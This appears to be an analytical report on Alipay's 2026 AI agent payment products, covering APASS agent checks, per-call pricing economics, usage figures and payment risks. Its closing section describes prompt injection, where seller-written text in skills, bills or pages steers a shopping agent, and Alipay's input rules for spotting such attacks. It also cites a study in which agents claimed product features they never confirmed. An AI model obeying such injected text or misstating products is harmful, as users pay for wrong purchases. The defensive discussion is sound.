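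Two weeks later, on 11 September, Ant announced its own KYA system, APASS. According to 财经网's *蚂蚁集团发布APASS，为智能体交易提供身份与风控服务* (2026), APASS deals with who an agent is, whom it represents, what it is allowed to do and whether its behaviour is trustworthy. Checking the last of these requires watching what the agent does.

An agent first registers with APASS. ITBear's *AI新经济走向真实商业，蚂蚁APASS构建Agent信任基础设施* (2026), which reads like a company text, describes an identity with three layers: a static identity, a runtime identity and the identity of the responsible party. ITBear doesn't define these layers. For an OpenClaw agent, the static identity would probably be the registered program, and the runtime identity would be the copy running on somebody's laptop, with whatever skills that person has added. The responsible party would probably be the person or company that answers for what the agent does.

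APASS repeats its checks after an agent registers, along six dimensions that ITBear doesn't name. It does this because an agent's goals and surroundings can change, and because one person may create an agent, run it on another company's platform and use it on behalf of an employer. Before a transaction, APASS checks the agent's identity and authority. During the transaction, it looks for unusual behaviour and departures from what the user intended. Afterwards, it keeps evidence for audits and for working out who was responsible.

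Ant has applied APASS to Alipay AI Pay, according to 李. When an agent tries to pay, there are three possible outcomes:

| What APASS finds | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| The agent is trustworthy and the payment is within its authority | The payment goes ahead |
| Something is in doubt | The user has to confirm |
| The agent has clearly exceeded its authority | APASS refuses the payment and keeps a record |

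Suppose a user has authorised one bag of a certain coffee each month for up to 80 yuan. An order for that coffee at 75 yuan should go through. If the agent picks a different brand because the usual one has sold out, APASS would probably ask the user. An order for headphones should fail.

The hard part is deciding what counts as doubt, and 李 doesn't report how APASS does this. It has to ask often enough to catch bad purchases without making users approve everything again. It is also unclear whether the first outcome replaces the user's own approval or only adds a check before it. In the April sequence, the user pays by hand, so APASS could refuse a payment but couldn't make one.

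ITBear reports that more than one million agents have connected to APASS and that 110,000 of them, about one in nine, are active, but it doesn't define "active". The agents come from 442 providers and include personal assistants, work tools, devices and agents that serve merchants. These figures don't include how many payments APASS has checked, referred to a user or refused, so they show how widely Ant has distributed the system but not how well it works.

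### An agent that checks the order

On the same day as APASS, Alipay announced the wallet agent, which would check orders against users' requests. Alipay couldn't do this with the spring skills, because they didn't send it users' requests. In an A2M purchase, the buyer's agent sends Alipay the bill and a few optional details, such as the name of its language model.

For ordinary checkout links, Alipay has the agent submit a summary with exactly three items: the service, the amount and the recipient. The agent takes these from the checkout link and order details, and is not allowed to include the conversation. If a user asked for tea and the agent ordered coffee, the summary would accurately describe the coffee order, so only the user could notice the mistake.

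The wallet agent would have the full record of the purchase, including the request, the budget, the steps the shopping agent took and the final order. In 李's coffee example, it checks that the drink is what the user wanted, that Qwen stayed within its authority and that the amount is right. This would be a better check, but users would presumably lose some privacy, because the wallet agent would need to see some of what they said to Qwen. The spring skills kept that out of the payment summary.

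It isn't clear who confirms the result before the wallet agent pays. If the user does, this is still assisted payment. If the wallet agent does, one program approves another program's purchase. When a user asks only for "a coffee", software would then choose the shop, the drink and the price, which comes close to autonomous payment under general conditions.

The wallet agent was only a plan in September. 黄心怡's *支付宝将推AI钱包智能体* (2026) and TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026) both describe it as an upcoming product, and Alipay does not appear to have released it since.

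### Where the September features fit

Alipay also presented three shopping features at the September event. With recurring orders, the user authorises an agent to order a product at fixed intervals. With target-price buying, the agent places an order when the price falls below an amount the user has set. With restock buying, the agent orders a chosen product when it is released or restocked.

All three features depend on a condition that the user sets in advance, so they belong under preset conditions if the agent pays as well as orders. 李 says the agent places the order automatically, but that may not include payment, since Chinese shopping sites often let a buyer order first and pay a little later. If the user still had to pay by hand, the features would work more like alerts and be of little use when a bargain appears at three in the morning, so automatic payment seems more likely.

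The features don't protect users equally well from high prices. Target-price buying caps what the agent can pay. A recurring order fixes the product and the date, but the price could rise between orders. 李 mentions no price condition for restock buying, and goods that sell out are the most likely to come back at a higher price. Alipay may well let users add a maximum, and it would be wise to set one.

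Machine Pay, AI Shou's automatic metered charging, also belongs under preset conditions, assuming the user has agreed to the price beforehand. A meter records use but doesn't limit it, so a user would want a spending cap here too, but 李 doesn't mention one.

Reports differ on whether the shopping features were ready to use. 李 and 黄心怡 write that Alipay had launched them and that only the wallet agent was still to come. TechNode writes that the wallet agent "will support" recurring purchases, assisted buying and assisted booking, which suggests that at least some of these features depend on a product that didn't yet exist. None of the three reports names a shop where customers could already use them.

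| Product or feature | Likely stage | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Shou at launch (April) | Assisted | Live |
| AI Wallet (May) | Assisted, or preset conditions if one authorisation covers several payments | Live |
| Abao (June) | Assisted | Live in a public test |
| Rules and spending allowances (by June) | Preset conditions | Reported as available |
| Recurring, target-price and restock buying (September) | Preset conditions | Announced as launched, but availability unclear |
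| Machine Pay (September) | Preset conditions | Announced as launched, but availability unclear |
| Wallet agent (September) | Depends on who confirms the result | Planned |

If the shopping features pay automatically, the convention requires Alipay to report them to the association before opening them to the public. None of the three reports mentions Alipay doing so.

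## What can a business sell to agents, and what does it earn?

A business can use Alipay to charge for almost anything it can deliver over the internet, from one search result to a month's use of a skill. Each sale to an agent brings in very little. The launch example charges 0.02 yuan a call, so 10,000 calls would earn 200 yuan before costs. The seller keeps most of that if the calls are short. But a one-person company may struggle to get 10,000 calls, because agents first have to find its service and people have to let them pay.

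### Why charge by the call?

Suppose a data service costs 10 yuan a month by subscription, or 0.02 yuan per request. The subscription is cheaper only for someone who makes more than 500 requests a month. An agent that needs three results in the middle of a task can buy them for 0.06 yuan, while its user would be unlikely to subscribe for a month just to get them.

Charging by the call used to take a lot of work, though. The seller had to give each customer an account and an access key, count the calls made with each key, bill for them, collect the money and check that the payments matched the calls.

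Alibaba Cloud's *ReadPage billing* describes how a large company bills for one of its information services. Alibaba Cloud counts valid requests, calculates the charge each day and deducts it from the customer's account. If the customer's figures differ from Alibaba Cloud's by 1% or more, project and technical contacts from both sides review the data. If the difference is smaller, the bill uses Alibaba Cloud's figures. In a one-person company, the owner would have to fill both contact roles, and at 0.02 yuan a call, a 1% difference over 10,000 calls is worth about 2 yuan.

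A2M removes most of this work. Each request is a separate order and the buyer pays first, so the seller has no monthly total to dispute and no unpaid bills to collect. The seller still has to connect its server to Alipay and keep the service running. It may also learn less about its customers, because an agent can buy without opening an account with the seller.

### From single requests to metered use

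Alipay's first way of paying the makers of agents was closer to a busker's hat. In June 2025 it worked with Alibaba Cloud on a feature that let users tip an agent's developer, as reported in KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud adds tipping for AI agents*. AI Shou added a fixed price for a single request in April 2026, and Alipay has since extended the range to other kinds of sale:

| Product | What the seller charges for | How the buyer pays |
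| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Shou at launch (April 2026) | One result, such as a search or a report | Per request |
| Token Pay (May) | Tokens and memberships from AI model companies | Top-up or subscription |
| Vibe Pay (September) | A web page or mini-program that a developer built with AI | Per use |
| Skill Pay (September) | A skill that agents call | Once or monthly |
| Machine Pay (September) | A service that agents use repeatedly | By metered use |

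Alipay introduced Token Pay alongside the AI Wallet on 26 May (Alipay, 2026). Token Pay handles subscriptions from customers around the world and lets users top up their tokens inside an agent. Two Chinese AI model companies, MiniMax and Stepfun, agreed to use Alipay's AI payment products for top-ups, memberships and marketing campaigns, according to Electronic Payments International. These companies already have customer accounts and count tokens, so they have less need for a separate payment on every call. A user can pay 50 yuan once and spend it over thousands of requests.

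Vibe Pay is named after "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI model. 李 compares it to a shopkeeper taping a payment code to the door, because the developer gets paid each time somebody uses the page or mini-program. The customer seems to be a person rather than an agent, so Vibe Pay extends AI Shou to software made with AI, whoever uses it.

Skill Pay covers protecting a skill, setting its price and collecting the money. Skills need protection because they are mostly text files, which a buyer could copy. 李 doesn't explain how Alipay prevents this. One approach would be to keep the valuable part on the seller's server and give the buyer only enough instructions to call it.

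Some of the September products may be new names for existing ones. By July, Alipay offered "AI pay-per-use" (AI按量付费), which 凤凰网科技's *支付宝升级AI支付开发者激励计划，最高提供5660元Token补贴* (2026) describes as charging agents automatically for API calls, digital content or computing power. This seems very similar to Machine Pay. Alipay also had a service for collecting payments on websites, which individuals could use and which overlaps with Vibe Pay, and another for mobile apps. The mobile service covers shopping and membership top-ups on iOS, Android and Huawei's HarmonyOS, so its customers are ordinary app users.

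### Fees and the waiver

The launch-day fee waiver for individual developers ends on 31 December 2026, a date 凤凰网科技 repeated on 29 July. Alipay does not appear to have extended it since, so individual developers can expect a fee from January 2027.

The waiver may not cover everything an individual sells. 凤凰网科技 mentions it only for pay-per-use, not for the website or mobile services. FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure* (2026) describes a May promise of zero processing fees and token incentives for individual developers. That promise sounds broader, but the article doesn't list the products it applies to.

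The July report doesn't give the standard rate either. Chinese payment companies often charge merchants around 0.6% for online payments, and the calculations below use that rate. Alipay's contract with a seller may set a different rate.

A platform that also brings in customers can charge far more. WeChat's *虚拟支付技术服务费*, the fee schedule for virtual goods in the messaging app's mini-programs, sets a standard rate of 10% for tools and AI-generated content on Android, HarmonyOS and Windows. A temporary incentive cuts this to 1% in 2026 for one-off purchases, but the full 10% still applies to memberships. On iPhones, sellers currently pay 15%, all of which goes to Apple. If Alipay starts bringing customers to sellers as well as processing their payments, it could have a reason to charge more than 0.6%.

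For now, Alipay is paying developers to join. Under a scheme that ran from 29 July to 21 August, those who connected one of the three July services earned Alibaba Cloud tokens according to how many paying users they had:

| Paying users | Tokens added | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 yuan | 10 yuan |
| 100 | 50 yuan | 60 yuan |
| 1,000 | 100 yuan | 160 yuan |
| 5,000 | 500 yuan | 660 yuan |
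| 50,000 | 5,000 yuan | 5,660 yuan |

Most of the advertised 5,660 yuan was therefore out of reach for a small seller. But the rewards at the lower levels were generous compared with sales. If 1,000 people each bought one call at 0.02 yuan, the seller would take in 20 yuan and receive tokens worth 160 yuan. The tokens aren't cash, but they would cover much of the seller's own model use.

### What 10,000 calls bring in

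A seller that charges 0.02 yuan per call takes in 200 yuan from 10,000 paid calls. A 0.6% fee takes 1.20 yuan of that and leaves 198.80 yuan. If the seller uses a language model to produce the answers, that is probably its other main cost.

Alibaba Cloud's *AI PaaS billing rules* lists qwen-flash, a cheap model, at 0.0002 yuan per 1,000 tokens of input and 0.0015 yuan per 1,000 tokens of output. A call that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost 0.001 yuan for input and 0.00075 yuan for output, or 0.00175 yuan in total. At that rate, 10,000 calls cost 17.50 yuan, and the seller keeps 181.30 yuan.

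Longer calls change the result quickly, partly because Alibaba Cloud raises its prices for requests above about 128,000 tokens:

| Input and output per call | Model cost per call | Model cost of 10,000 calls | Left from 200 yuan after model costs and a 0.6% fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 and 500 tokens | 0.00175 yuan | 17.50 yuan | 181.30 yuan |
| 50,000 and 2,000 tokens | 0.013 yuan | 130 yuan | 68.80 yuan |
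| 150,000 and 2,000 tokens | 0.102 yuan | 1,020 yuan | A loss of 821.20 yuan |

A seller who charges the same price for every call could lose money when a buyer submits a very long document. The seller could refuse long requests or charge more for them, since an A2M server issues a new bill for each request. If every call uses the same long instructions, the seller may also save money by having Alibaba Cloud store them, because it charges half price for stored input in the lowest price band.

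These figures exclude the cost of the server, the seller's time and any data the seller has to buy. One web search per call, at DeepSeek's price of 0.005 yuan, would add 50 yuan per 10,000 calls, leaving 131.30 yuan in the cheapest case.

Even without the searches, the seller would have to sell about 331,000 short calls a month, or roughly 11,000 a day, to make a living of 6,000 yuan a month after costs. A well-known search supplier might manage that, but it is a lot for somebody selling one skill. For most one-person companies, charging more per call seems a better plan than trying to sell so many.

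The payment fee barely matters in any of these cases. A 1% fee would take 2 yuan out of 200, and even WeChat's standard 10% would take 20. A small seller would probably gain more from shortening its prompts than from the fee waiver.

### Fractions of a fen

A percentage fee is awkward on a sale this small. A 0.6% fee on 0.02 yuan is 0.00012 yuan, or about one eightieth of a fen, China's smallest coin, worth 0.01 yuan. Alipay keeps the balance in whole fen, so the fee it takes depends on how it rounds.

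If Alipay rounded each fee to the nearest fen, it would collect nothing from 10,000 calls, because a single sale must reach about 0.84 yuan to produce a fee. If it rounded each fee up, it would take one fen per call, or 100 yuan in total, which is half the seller's revenue. If it applied the percentage to total sales instead, it would take the expected 1.20 yuan.

Alipay doesn't explain how it rounds fees in the launch coverage. Rounding doesn't affect individual developers during the waiver, but from January it could matter more than the rate itself. A seller of cheap calls should check whether the contract sets a minimum fee per transaction as well as a percentage.

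Rounding is a problem for prices as well as fees. DeepSeek's web search costs half a fen, so a seller charging in whole fen couldn't sell a single search at that price. It would have to sell two at a time, raise the price to one fen (0.01 yuan), or keep a running total and charge later. Machine Pay's metered charging would suit a running total, which would solve the rounding problem for both the price and the fee.

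But with running totals, someone again has to count the calls and settle disagreements about the count. If the buyer pays afterwards and the buyer's account is empty, someone also has to bear the loss. Alipay could do the counting, so the seller still wouldn't have to build a billing system. 李 doesn't mention how often Machine Pay settles or who is responsible for an unpaid total.

### One developer's price list

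The independent developer whose five skills use Alipay's version of HTTP 402 goes by the name 相光域 (Xiangguangyu). Glama has the full price list:

| Skill | What the buyer gets | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBTI Analysis | How 2 to 20 people's personality types interact | 0.10 yuan |
| Weekly Radar | A selection of AI tools, with their pros and cons | 0.10 yuan |
| Game Audio Brief | An audio specification written from one sentence | 0.10 yuan |
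| Deep Analysis | A five-step analysis that ends in a prediction | 0.50 yuan |
| Fact Check | Three rounds of checking, with sources | 0.50 yuan |

The buyer doesn't have to register, subscribe or prepay. These prices are 5 to 25 times the 0.02 yuan in the launch example, but a 0.6% fee on one sale would still be less than a fen (0.01 yuan).

The listing shows what one developer hopes to charge, but it doesn't include sales figures, so it doesn't show what the developer earns. To take in 5,000 yuan, the developer would need 10,000 sales of the skills priced at 0.50 yuan, such as fact checks, or 50,000 sales of those priced at 0.10 yuan.

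What the buyer gets for the money is also a little unclear. The developer advertises a price "per call", but according to the listing, the tool that handles payment returns the skill's complete instruction file. If an agent can follow those instructions by itself, the buyer could save the file and run the skill again without paying, so the developer would be selling repeated use for the price of one call. However, the developer would have almost no model costs, because the skill would run on the buyer's own model.

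Skill Pay seems to suit a file like this better. The developer could charge more for a one-off purchase or set a monthly price if Alipay's protection works.

### The case for 500 payments a minute

The strongest commercial hopes for products like AI Shou depend on agents buying far more often than people do. Zhao Penglan, a senior partner at the investment firm BAI Capital, made this argument on a panel in Shanghai in September, according to 财经网's promotional article *AI重塑支付* (2026). Zhao said an agent researching an investment might make 500 data calls in one minute, each costing a few US cents or less, and that a personal credit card used this way would be blocked the next day.

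Zhao argues that these payments would be new business. People don't buy data 500 times a minute, so a payment company that could handle such purchases might earn money from sales that didn't exist before. When an agent orders a cup of milk tea, by contrast, the tea shop may only have moved an existing sale to a different app.

The April version of AI Shou can't do this because a person has to approve each payment. At 15 seconds each, 500 approvals would take just over two hours, and most of Alipay's five-minute payment links would expire first. The argument therefore depends on spending allowances or Machine Pay, where the user agrees once and later charges are automatic.

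An agent that makes 500 calls may also not need to make 500 payments. If all the calls go to one data company, an ordinary account with a daily bill works well, as it already does for Alibaba Cloud's customers. Separate payments are more useful when an agent buys a few results each from 50 sellers it has never used before, because opening 50 accounts would be impractical. Even then, Alipay could keep a running total for each seller and move the money once a day, so the advantage would come from using one payment account for many sellers rather than from making each payment instantly.

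The buyer also has to want this much data. At 0.02 yuan a call, 500 calls a minute cost 600 yuan an hour. At 3 US cents a call, which is within Zhao's range, they cost $900 an hour. Few people would let an agent spend that much without a firm limit, and a company that expected to buy so much would probably negotiate a bulk price.

But a seller has good reason to charge such an agent by use. At 500 requests a minute, the short calls from the earlier example would cost the seller 0.875 yuan a minute in model fees. An agent would use up a 10 yuan monthly subscription in less than 12 minutes at that rate. Sellers can limit the loss by capping calls, but per-call pricing makes a heavy user profitable.

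Lin Zhengmao, Ant's director of AI payments, predicted on the same panel that agents will soon start more payments than people do. This could come true by number of payments even if the total amount of money stayed small, since one agent working at Zhao's pace would make 30,000 payments in an hour. Zhao, an investor, was still looking forward to payments designed for AI reaching product-market fit, or meeting real demand, which suggests that Zhao expects the market to arrive but hasn't yet seen it.

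### How does an agent find a seller?

An agent can't buy from a service it doesn't know about. In the launch example, the user has already found the seller and installs its skill first. A person also has to find Xiangguangyu's five skills. The developer's tool for discovering skills lists only those five, and an agent can use the tool only after somebody has connected it to the developer's software.

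Glama's page for these skills also suggests competing services, including one that offers agents more than 10,000 APIs with pay-per-call billing and a marketplace that accepts Alipay. A developer who uses the skills can avoid building a billing system but may still have no customers.

Lin argued that sellers used to win people's attention through brands and marketing, and will now have to win agents' trust before agents recommend or call them. He did not explain how a new seller would earn that trust. An agent could compare prices and test whether a service responds, but it would find it harder to judge the quality of a report before paying for it. Free previews and reliable records of earlier purchases would help.

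Businesses can reach customers through Alipay's AI open platform, which launched on 7 July. A business connects its service once, as a skill, an agent or an MCP plug-in. It can then reach users of Alipay's assistant Abao and, if it chooses, users of other companies' phone assistants, car systems and smart glasses. A language model matches each request with a suitable service and can combine several services in one task, so a seller of something narrow, such as museum opening hours, might get business from people who have never heard of it.

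Small sellers may have to wait to join the platform. According to 财经网, it opened by invitation to companies and service providers, and the first to join included KFC, the drinks chain Mixue and the ride-hailing company Didi. The article doesn't mention individual developers or explain how the model chooses between two similar services and whether a seller can pay for a better position. If many agents come to rely on the platform, those rules could affect a seller's income much more than the payment fee does.

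A seller could also send out its own agent to look for customers. Tristan, the founder of the start-up 自然选择, told the panel about a user who complained online that flights from Shanghai to Tokyo were too expensive over the Qingming holiday. Another user's agent, which was selling tickets, noticed the post, asked for more information and recommended a flight, though the first user had never asked to buy one. Looking for customers this way makes sense for a plane ticket, but less for a 0.02 yuan search. If judging each post cost as much as one of the short calls above, reading a dozen posts would cost more than the sale of one search brings in.

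## How much is it used?

Alipay does not appear to have published any usage figures for AI Shou. Its published totals are for AI Pay, the consumer side of the system, and the purchases it mentions are mostly everyday ones such as milk tea, coffee and cinema tickets. A very large number of people tried paying through an agent in February 2026, while Alibaba was giving away drinks. People paid this way much less often over the next three months.

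| Published | Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February 2026 | Over 120 million | AI Pay transactions in one week, 5 to 11 February |
| 23 February | Over 100 million | AI Pay users |
| 26 May | 300 million | All transactions so far |
| 11 September | Up sevenfold | Purchasing tasks that users gave to agents, over five months |
| 11 September | Up threefold | Monthly payments per user |

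The figure of 120 million transactions comes from an Alipay release covering "the past week". Ant Group (2026) later gave the exact dates and announced the 100 million users. China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season* (2026) gives 120 million as the total for all of February, but the company's own releases give it as the total for one week.

It is slightly less clear what the May figure covers. TechNode Global attributes the 300 million transactions to AI Pay, while FashionUnited attributes them to Alipay's AI payment "infrastructure", which could include other products. *智能体商业6-12个月将迎爆发？* (陈, 2026) reports that Li Jiajia, co-president of Ant's digital payments group, has called them AI Pay transactions. The February and May counts therefore probably cover the same thing. If so, one week in February accounted for about 40% of the transactions AI Pay had processed by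 May, counting from its launch in September 2025.

### A week of free milk tea

On 6 February Alibaba began a 3 billion yuan Lunar New Year giveaway to promote its AI app Qwen. According to *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026), anyone who downloaded the app got a 25 yuan coupon for milk tea or holiday goods, and could earn more by inviting friends. Alibaba gave away over a million milk tea coupons in less than three hours, and so many people took part that some couldn't open the event page. A second round, with cash prizes of up to 2,888 yuan, started on 13 February.

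Jing Wang, writing for Alibaba's news site Alizila, reported that Qwen took over 120 million orders from 6 to 11 February. AI Pay processed almost exactly as many transactions from 5 to 11 February. The similar totals suggest that nearly all of AI Pay's transactions in its record week came from Qwen, although one order may not equal one payment, and people also used AI Pay in Luckin's ordering assistant and on Rokid's glasses. Deep News' *Alipay's AI Payment Service Processes Over 120 Million Transactions* also links AI Pay's momentum to the giveaway.

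The budget is consistent with this too, since 3 billion yuan would pay for 120 million coupons of 25 yuan. Some of the money presumably went on the cash prizes, so not every order can have used a full coupon. But the budget still came to about the price of a drink per order.

According to EHangzhou's *Qwen manages nearly 200 million AI orders during Spring Festival* (2026), Qwen's users placed nearly 200 million orders over the holiday. These included more than 100 million drinks: 55 million cups of milk tea, 35.16 million fruit teas and 11.38 million coffees.

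Some details in Alibaba's account suggest that the campaign reached people who don't usually try new apps. Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas, and about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase. This is good evidence that ordinary people can buy things through an agent, but because the campaign offered a free drink, it is much weaker evidence that they would do so without one.

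### After the giveaway

During the record week, AI Pay processed about 17 million transactions a day. Even if all the other 180 million transactions came between 12 February and 26 May, they would average only about 1.7 million a day, a tenth of the record week's rate.

Ordinary use was probably lower still, because the giveaway continued after 11 February. If EHangzhou's 200 million Qwen orders include the first 120 million, and users paid for all of them with AI Pay, that leaves about 100 million transactions for the three months after the holiday, or 1.1 million a day. The daily figure would be lower if some of those transactions date from before February.

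A million payments a day is small by Alipay's standards, though it would be a lot for most new products. Alipay's Tap! service, which lets people pay by touching a phone to a shop's terminal, passed 100 million payments a day in January. After its record week, AI Pay averaged less than 2% of that.

The average user had also made only about three payments in more than eight months, based on at least 100 million users and 300 million transactions. Alipay doesn't explain whether a "user" has paid at least once or has only turned the function on.

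According to KrASIA's *Alibaba's latest Qwen subsidies are a bet on agentic commerce*, Qwen grew from fewer than 10 million daily users in early February to 30 million at the holiday peak, then declined. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) cites a much higher peak, 73.5 million on 7 February, from the research firm QuestMobile, but also reports that daily use of AI apps fell after the holiday. One user it interviewed, a 19-year-old delivery driver named Li Hao, tried Qwen during the holiday, got a free milk tea and went back to a rival chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao.

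Li Jiajia disagrees that marketing explains the totals. According to 陈, Li said the 300 million transactions included taxis, takeaways and AI shopping, and came mainly from users' needs. That may be true of the payments made in March, April and May, but it is hard to believe of the total, because 40% of it came in a week when a company was handing out 25 yuan coupons.

A better reason to take the February surge seriously is that promotions have brought in lasting users before. George Chen, a technology analyst at the Asia Group, told Michigan Public that Alibaba and Tencent used similar promotions to compete over their payment apps a decade ago, which gave Chinese e-commerce a big boost. People who came for the money stayed because the apps were useful. The same could happen with agents, but the evidence would be repeat purchases at full price, and Alipay hasn't published a count of those.

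Alipay seems to have retention data, since Li said it now focuses more on retention and on how many users link a wallet than on the number of transactions. A retention rate for the people who joined in February would be more useful than any of the published totals.

Shoppers elsewhere haven't always liked buying inside a chatbot either. KrASIA reports that Walmart tested selling products directly in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A Walmart executive said conversion rates (the share of shoppers who buy) were three times lower than for products that required a click through to another site. But ChatGPT brought Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, so people may like an agent's suggestions more than its checkout.

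### The September growth rates

By mid-August Alipay had not updated its user or transaction totals since 26 May, 陈 reports. In September it released growth rates instead. According to 李, the number of purchasing tasks given to agents had grown sevenfold in the latest five months, and the number of monthly payments per user had grown threefold. (The Chinese wording could also mean that tasks rose to eight times their earlier level and payments to four times.)

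Neither rate comes with a starting figure, so a sevenfold rise could mean going from 100,000 tasks a month to 700,000, or from 10 million to 70 million. Growth is also measured from a quiet month, around April, after the holiday boom had faded. During this period, Alipay extended AI Pay to OpenClaw-type agents and opened its assistant Abao to the public, which gave people new ways to delegate purchases to AI.

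Not every task leads to a payment, since a user can ask an agent to find a flight and then decide not to buy it. But if payments had also grown sevenfold from the spring rate of 1.1 to 1.7 million a day, they would have reached roughly 8 to 12 million a day by September. That rate would still be below the February peak, but it would be impressive growth without a nationwide giveaway.

Payments per user could have risen even if total payments fell. Suppose 80 people each make one payment a month and 20 people each make six, for a total of 200 payments and an average of two. If the 80 occasional users leave, the remaining 20 make 120 payments, an average of six. Payments per user have tripled, while total payments have dropped by 40%. This can happen only if Alipay leaves inactive users out of the average, and it doesn't explain how it calculates the figure. The rise in tasks makes a fall in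 total payments less likely, but a new transaction total would have shown whether there was one.

### Is anyone selling through AI Shou?

Even less is known about how much sellers use AI Shou. Alipay gave no count of sellers, paid calls or revenue at launch, and it does not appear to have published one since. A purchase through AI Shou also counts as an AI Pay transaction when the buyer pays with AI Pay, so the 300 million may include some of these purchases. But AI Shou had been open for only four weeks by then, and none of Li Jiajia's examples was a search or a report sold to an agent.

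Summaries of the launch can give the impression that a usage figure for the product exists. TechIntelPro's *Alipay launches AI payment processing product for agentic economy* (2026) describes Bocha's 30 million daily calls as "using Alipay's AI payment product". If users had paid for each call through AI Pay, Bocha alone would have produced 300 million transactions in ten days.

At a conference in Hangzhou on 17 August, Alipay said that Abao could use more than 10,000 services and that some merchants' requests for development work were booked into next year. The merchants it named include McDonald's, Luckin, Didi and several parcel firms. These merchants sell ordinary goods and services to people who order through an assistant, and a business can connect to Abao without charging agents by the call.

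The 10,000 services may not be new businesses either. Alipay said in February that its app already had more than 10,000 services, so much of the work could be converting existing ones for Abao. The queue of merchants is a better sign of interest, but Alipay didn't say how many are in it, and its length also depends on how many developers Alipay and its partners have available.

A few outside numbers exist, but they are very small. An undated page on the skill registry skills.sh shows 60 installs across seven Alipay skills:

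| Skill | Installs |
| --- | --- |
| Merchant onboarding | 23 |
| Payment integration for sellers | 16 |
| Product introduction (the demonstration skill) | 5 |
| Paying for an HTTP 402 service | 4 |
| Paying through an ordinary checkout link | 4 |
| Linking a wallet | 4 |
| Payment feedback | 4 |

The count of 23 shows that few people had used this registry, but it doesn't measure how many sellers AI Shou has. Developers can get the same skills from other registries or from Alipay's own repository, and some agents come with AI Pay installed. A seller can also join through Alipay's website without installing a skill, while a curious developer or a security researcher can install one and never sell anything. The count also doesn't distinguish a seller with a million customers from one with none.

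Even an accurate transaction count would be a poor measure of how much money agents spend. If agents bought 120 million searches at 0.02 yuan each, the price in the launch example, sellers would receive 2.4 million yuan. The same number of drinks at 25 yuan each would bring in 3 billion yuan.

### Han's forecast

At the August conference, Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, predicted that commerce through agents would grow explosively within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. 每经网's *蚂蚁集团 CEO 韩歆毅：智能体商业将在6至12个月内爆发* (2026), published in the site's promotional column, gives his reasons: agents are getting better at long and complicated tasks, users are starting to want them, and businesses can now make money from them. Han also expects agents to make searching and comparing so easy that people will buy things that weren't worth the trouble before, expanding the whole market.

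The last point is the most relevant to AI Shou, because a single 0.02 yuan search is the kind of sale that used to be too much trouble. But Han runs the company that would process the payments, and didn't define "explosive" or give a checkable number.

Others in the industry were more cautious. A week later, the analyst Wang Pengbo told Yicai that most uses still only assisted with a transaction. Wang called agent payments an early-stage business. The angel investor Guo Tao expects gradual growth now that the holiday surge has passed, and told Yicai Global that merchants will quickly lose interest if they "cannot see tangible benefits". Wu Jia, who runs Alibaba's Qwen business, also said that agent commerce still had to grow, according to 陈.

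Wang's view and Han's forecast could both be right. Wang was describing the present, and people could order far more coffee through agents while still approving every payment themselves. That growth would help Luckin and Alipay but do little for someone selling searches at 0.02 yuan each.

By 11 September, Han was saying that the "ChatGPT moment" of agent commerce had already arrived. In the same speech, Han admitted that supply and demand weren't yet reinforcing each other. *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：智能体商业的ChatGPT时刻已经到来* (陈, 2026) reports Han as saying that users want to buy through agents but can't find good services, while merchants see no users and are afraid to invest. This admission is hard to reconcile with the first claim and seems more believable, since Han had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

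Alipay is trying to overcome this with more subsidies. In August it offered developers and merchants free tokens, lower payment fees and extra tokens for real sales. These may well attract sellers, but they will also make the next set of figures harder to interpret. Lunar New Year falls in early February 2027, just before the period in Han's forecast begins, and another free milk tea promotion could easily produce a record week.

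## What can go wrong in an agent payment?

An agent can buy the wrong report, pay for the right one twice, or pay a seller who sends nothing. In the April version of AI Shou, the user sees each order before paying, which should catch some of these mistakes. Alipay's technical safeguards mainly make sure that the money goes to the merchant named on the bill, and they do much less to protect a buyer from a bad seller.

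### The agent misreads the request

Suppose a user asks for this year's report on electric buses and the agent orders last year's. Alipay's summary of the order includes the product's name, so the user can spot the mistake if the name includes the year.

If the agent misunderstands what the user wants to search for, the mistake is harder to catch. The bill may list the purchase only as "web search", and the summary doesn't show the search question. Alipay has the agent explain each payment command before running it, but the command that contains the question runs after the payment. Unless the agent has already mentioned the question, the user learns what it was only after paying 0.02 yuan.

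Agents get orders wrong fairly often, at least when they run on smaller models. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested shopping agents built on models that anyone can download. The agents filled the cart exactly right in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the model. The weakest was Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, which also made the fewest calls to its shopping tools. Some tasks involved complicated baskets, but even on direct purchases, two of the models were right only 59% of the time.

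A common cause of failure is that the agent guesses what a product offers. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examined 69 failed shopping runs, and in 27 of them the agent claimed product features it had never confirmed, usually because it inferred them from the title. This could be a bigger problem with digital reports than with physical products such as kettles, because the title may be all the agent can see before somebody pays.

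None of the technical safeguards in Alipay's skill compares the order with the request. The wallet agent that Alipay announced in September is supposed to do this, but for now the user has to. Cui Wei, president of the clearing house NetsUnion, warned in August of disputes caused by AI misjudgement and misuse of authorisation, Xinhua reports.

### Text that steers the agent

Prompt injection means using outside text to change what a language model does. A model receives the user's request, the skill's instructions and any web pages as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Someone who controls a web page can therefore add text meant for agents, such as an instruction to choose a particular product.

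In an A2M purchase, the agent may read text written by the seller in the seller's skill, the response that comes with the bill, the product's name and the report itself. Snyk's reviews of Alipay's buyer skill list this as a risk, because the agent accepts a bill from any server that returns a 402 code.

Alipay limits the damage such text can do. The agent doesn't decode the bill, so it doesn't read what the seller wrote there. Inputs to the payment tool have to follow strict rules:

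- A file name can contain only letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and full stops.
- A trade number must be exactly 32 digits.
- The seller's address must start with "https://" and can't contain characters that the computer might interpret as commands.

If an input breaks one of these rules, the agent must stop and treat it as a possible attack. It must also stop if the payment tool returns suspicious code or a link outside alipay.com, alipay.net and alipay.cn.

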